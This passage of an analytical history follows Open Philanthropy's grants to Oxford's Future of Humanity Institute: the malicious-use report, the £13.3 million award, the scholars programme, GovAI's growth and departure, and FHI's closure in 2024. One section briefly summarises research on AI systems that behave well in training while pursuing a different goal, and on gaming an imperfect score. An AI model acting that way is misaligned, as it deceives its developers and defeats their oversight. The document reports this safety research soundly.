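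"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" covered only deliberate harm, using technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years. It excluded accidents and races between developers. Its central argument was that AI could reduce the work needed to carry out attacks. In spear phishing, for example, an attacker researches a victim and writes a message that this particular person is likely to trust. This takes time, so attackers had to choose between a few convincing messages and many crude ones. If AI could do the research and writing, they could send convincing messages in bulk, and more people would be able to carry out such attacks.

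Brundage and colleagues expected similar changes in physical attacks, such as those using drones, and in political attacks, such as targeted propaganda and mass surveillance. They also expected new kinds of attack, including attacks on the AI systems that defenders use. They recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers and that AI researchers consider possible misuse when choosing what to work on. More controversially, they suggested exploring limits on openness, such as assessing the risks of some research before publishing it. They disagreed among themselves on many points and did not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run.

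The workshop came before the general support, and FHI had announced it in January as a SAIRC event. The report acknowledged a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which funded SAIRC, and did not list Open Philanthropy as a funder. Open Philanthropy's money may have helped indirectly during the year of writing, for instance by supporting Lyle, who joined FHI that spring and worked on the report. Open Philanthropy contributed most clearly through its employee Helen Toner, who attended the workshop and was the report's fourth author.

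## Open Philanthropy's award of up to £13.3 million in 2018

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded FHI up to £13.3 million over three years, about eight times the general support of 2017. It committed £6 million at the outset and made the rest conditional on hiring. FHI called the donation the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

Spread evenly, the full sum came to about £4.4 million a year, more than three times the £1.3 million that FHI had planned to spend in 2017. But if FHI hired nobody, it would receive only the first £6 million, or £2 million a year. The condition protected Open Philanthropy from paying for posts that FHI could not fill, but any delay in hiring would also hold back the money. Open Philanthropy did not publish how many people FHI had to hire, or by when.

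The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (10 October 2018) describes the later money as "earmarked for the recruitment of staff", which sounds more like a purpose than a condition. FHI and Open Philanthropy both described a condition, so the school probably worded it loosely. The article also names a second donor, Good Ventures, the foundation that had run Open Philanthropy until 2017.

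### How the figures changed

Open Philanthropy updated the sums in November 2018, June 2019, September 2019, December 2020 and January 2021. Good Ventures still has the figures as they stood after the third update, while Open Philanthropy has those from after the fifth:

| | September 2019 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that FHI could receive | £13,328,434 | £13,428,434 |
| Committed so far | $12,066,809.93 | $12,250,810 |

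The ceiling rose by exactly £100,000 and the commitment by about $184,000, both in the last two updates. Neither organisation gave a reason.

By September 2019, Open Philanthropy had committed more than the initial £6 million but less than the maximum of £13.3 million, which suggests that FHI had met part of the hiring condition. The exact share committed is unknown because the maximum is in pounds and the commitment is in dollars, converted at rates that Open Philanthropy did not publish. The commitment would equal £6 million only if a pound were worth about $2, and £13.3 million only if a pound were worth about 91 cents. The actual rate was well between the two throughout this period.

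### What the money was for

Open Philanthropy intended the award for work on risks from advanced AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy. The largest parts were for a training programme led by Owen Cotton-Barratt and for keeping and attracting staff in biosecurity and at GovAI. FHI also mentioned technical AI safety and full funding for up to eight graduate students.

Not all of the £13.3 million was AI funding. Technical AI safety was not among the largest parts of the award, and Open Philanthropy did not publish how much went to each part.

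Open Philanthropy also published far less of its reasoning than in 2017. Nick Beckstead investigated both grants, but the 2018 page only briefly describes the sums and purposes. In the joint announcement, Beckstead praised FHI's "major contributions" and said he hoped the money would bring talented new people into the field. Open Philanthropy did not address the four reservations it had published a year earlier, so its public explanation does not show whether FHI had overcome them or Open Philanthropy had decided they mattered less.

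### The Research Scholars Programme

FHI set up the training programme because applicants for its jobs often seemed too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's, as Sandberg explains in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the institute's final report. FHI decided to give promising people two years in a paid post to develop a wider view.

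According to FHI's *Research Scholars Programme*, scholars could work on topics other than macrostrategy, or do something other than research, such as advising a government, writing software or setting up a new institution. They had to choose their projects by thinking about long-term consequences first. By default they worked in six-week cycles with something like a project supervisor, then took on a major project in the second year. This arrangement was a plausible remedy for the weak supervision of junior staff that had worried Open Philanthropy in 2017.

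FHI's Research Scholars Programme took nine of about 150 applicants in its first round and ten of about 250 in its second. In *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (2020), Rose Hadshar, the programme's project manager, counted 19 scholars by August 2020. Hadshar was then inviting applications for a third group, for which FHI planned eight places.

Ten scholars left that autumn. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* has the plans of eight of them:

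- Three took posts at FHI. Cassidy Nelson was already acting co-lead of the biotechnology team, Chris van Merwijk joined the AI safety team and Max Daniel became a project manager for the scholars' programme.
- Ashwin Acharya became an analyst at a research centre on security and emerging technology.
- Carina Prunkl went to Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI.
- Ondrej Bajgar had an offer to study for a doctorate in autonomous intelligent machines at Oxford, with funding from DeepMind and a UK research council.
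- Ozzie Gooen had a $200,000 grant to run the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute.
- Xavier Tierney began a master's degree in economics.

About half of the eight went on to jobs or study that probably involved AI. This is encouraging for a programme meant to bring people into the field, but FHI had chosen its scholars from a large pool, and some might have found similar work without the programme.

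The graduate scholarships were for doctoral (DPhil) students at Oxford. Sandberg's report mentions students of law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. As with the scholars, FHI was funding people whose later work might have nothing to do with AI.

### GovAI from 2018 to 2020

GovAI grew steadily after the award, according to its annual reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020:

| Year | Core researchers | Affiliates and collaborators | Work published |
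|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | no number given | more than 10 research outputs |
| 2019 | 7 | 16 | 1 major report, 9 academic publications, 4 opinion articles |
| 2020 | 9 | 21 | 2 major reports, 15 academic publications, 5 opinion articles or blog posts |

Adding up the publications in GovAI's reports would exaggerate its output. Five papers in the 2020 report were already in the 2019 one, because a conference had accepted them in 2019 for its meeting in February 2020. Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world and the paper on offence and defence also appear twice, as manuscripts in 2018 and as journal articles in 2019. GovAI also listed work that other organisations led. For example, OpenAI researchers led a 2020 report on how AI developers could make their claims easier to check. Only three of its 59 authors were GovAI researchers, and six more were GovAI affiliates.

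Much of the work listed for 2018 came too early for the award to have paid for it. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* came out in March, four months before the award. Ding placed China's AI strategy in the context of its earlier science and technology plans, and built an index for comparing countries' AI potential based on factors such as hardware, data and skilled scientists. Sandberg credits the report with correcting several common misconceptions about competition between the United States and China. The report on malicious uses of AI and the first version of the survey of AI experts also came out before the award. Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* followed later in 2018, but he had begun writing it in 2017.

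The award more plausibly funded work by people who arrived afterwards. Toby Shevlane joined as a researcher in 2019 and wrote a paper with Dafoe on whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Disclosing a software flaw often does more good than harm, since the software's makers can then repair it, but they argued that the same cannot be assumed for AI research. The paper continues the discussion of openness that Bostrom had begun with support from the European Research Council.

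In another 2019 article, Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot questioned the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. They added structural risks, in which AI changes the situation that decision-makers face. For example, if AI made a surprise attack more likely to succeed, two competent governments might feel pressure to act quickly in a crisis, even if neither wanted a war and all their systems worked as intended.

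GovAI had other funders in these years. By the end of 2018 it had received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund had also made a $250,000 grant, on which GovAI worked with Baobao Zhang, a political scientist. In early 2019, Zhang and Dafoe published a survey of 2,000 Americans' views on AI. The Fund's grant is more likely to have paid for the survey than Open Philanthropy's award, although GovAI's annual reports do not match funders with projects.

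GovAI started a summer fellowship in 2019 and received more than 250 applications for what became five places. It had also appointed Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung to manage projects, together filling one and a half full-time posts, and hoped that this would help it grow faster.

### Technical AI safety

There is less evidence of growth in technical AI safety. Van Merwijk's move from the scholars' programme to the safety team in 2020 is the clearest case of the award helping FHI, at least indirectly, to fill a technical post. While a scholar, van Merwijk wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) with researchers at MIRI and elsewhere. They examined what might happen if training produces an AI system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Such a system could perform well in training while pursuing a different goal from the one its developers had in mind.

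FHI researchers also continued earlier lines of work. Ryan Carey tested a method called quantilization in 2019. If developers score an AI system on an imperfect measure of what they want, a system that looks for the highest possible score may reach it in a way they didn't intend. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the better-scoring actions that a person might take. In Carey's experiments, this often improved results on what the developers wanted, but it sometimes did worse than imitating people. Stuart Armstrong set out a plan for combining a person's often inconsistent preferences into a single description that an AI system could follow. Armstrong had been at FHI since 2011, and the award may have helped to keep him there.

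### Talent, money and permission to hire

Larks, a charity reviewer who compared AI safety organisations for donors each December, wrote in 2019 that FHI seemed "more limited by talent than by money". Larks had reached the same view in 2018 but noted problems with the phrase. FHI did not reply to questions about donations in either year, so Larks judged without its input and could not estimate its reserves, though the reviews did so for several other groups.

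The 2018 review also gave the award as $13.4 million, apparently with a dollar sign instead of a pound sign, and described it as largely for AI safety research, which is narrower than Open Philanthropy's own description. But Larks was surely right that money was no longer FHI's main problem, since much of the award was on hold until FHI hired more people.

A shortage of "talent" is a less satisfactory explanation. FHI had about 400 applications for its first 19 research scholars, and GovAI had 50 applications for each place on its first fellowship. Experienced researchers may have been much scarcer than applicants for junior posts, but a shortage of people cannot be the whole explanation if the institute also had trouble employing those it wanted.

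Sandberg writes that a large part of the award remained unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped hiring altogether. He adds that senior people from disciplines outside philosophy were almost impossible to appoint. If so, the hiring rules were a particular obstacle to technical AI safety, for which FHI would have wanted senior computer scientists.

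Sandberg worked at FHI and acknowledges that the report is not unbiased. It contains no reply from the faculty. He also admits that FHI put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty, misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages, and did not adapt its informal structure well as it grew.

FHI grew considerably before the freeze, reaching about 40 staff, not counting interns and visitors. Its offices were fullest in October 2019. The 24 people it had reported for 2016 included associates, so the increase in paid staff was probably larger than these figures suggest. FHI was also short of space and was already planning a move to larger offices in late 2018, but it didn't move until the pandemic.

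### Further grants and the hiring freeze

Open Philanthropy kept funding FHI's programmes for people early in their careers:

- In February 2020 it gave $939,263 for new DPhil positions.
- In May 2020 it gave £1,298,023 ($1,586,224) to hire more research scholars.
- In 2021 it gave $3,121,861 over two years for early-career programmes.

A committee set the size of all three grants by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy referred readers to its earlier write-ups for the arguments for and against, so it did not publish an assessment of the 2018 award with these grants either.

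FHI was given more money for scholars when much of the 2018 award was still unspent, most likely because that award was a series of grants for different purposes, and its money for the scholars' programme covered costs only until 2021. Anyone who started a two-year post in the autumn of 2020 would still be there in 2022.

According to Sandberg, the faculty froze fundraising and hiring from 2020. The freeze cannot have blocked everything at once, since FHI was seeking new scholars in August 2020 and the 2021 grant came through the university. But there were signs of contraction. In the summer of 2020, FHI ran a remote research fellowship for 27 people, chosen from about 300 applicants, according to *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*, but it did not open the fellowship to applications in 2021.

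FHI was especially vulnerable to a freeze because it relied on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg estimates that it offered an extension to perhaps 30% of the people it hired. If all 40 staff had been on such contracts, 13 to 20 would have ended each year, and FHI would have needed roughly 9 to 14 new people a year to stay the same size. Some staff had been there much longer, so the real number was lower, but even a short freeze would have shrunk the institute quickly.

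Routine administration had also become slow. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account within the faculty. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 for FHI's administration and operations through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside the university.

### GovAI's departure and FHI's closure

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit. Sandberg attributes the move to the faculty's restrictions. GovAI's announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, gives a more immediate cause, which is that DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role and the university would not let him hold both posts. The two explanations are compatible, since a more flexible university might have found a way to keep both Dafoe and the centre.

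Open Philanthropy continued to support GovAI outside Oxford. By July 2022, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and smaller sums from other funders, according to the EA Forum's page *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

In 2026 GovAI is still independent. It does research for publication and for governments and companies, and runs fellowships and visitor programmes. Ben Garfinkel took over from Dafoe in 2021. Dafoe is now Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance at Google DeepMind. He and Eric Drexler are still GovAI affiliates. GovAI lists five staff who work on hiring and talent, the same number as were in its whole core research team in 2018.

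FHI lost its largest team when GovAI left, and the freeze made it hard to build another. Several lead researchers and most of the junior ones left over the following years. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.
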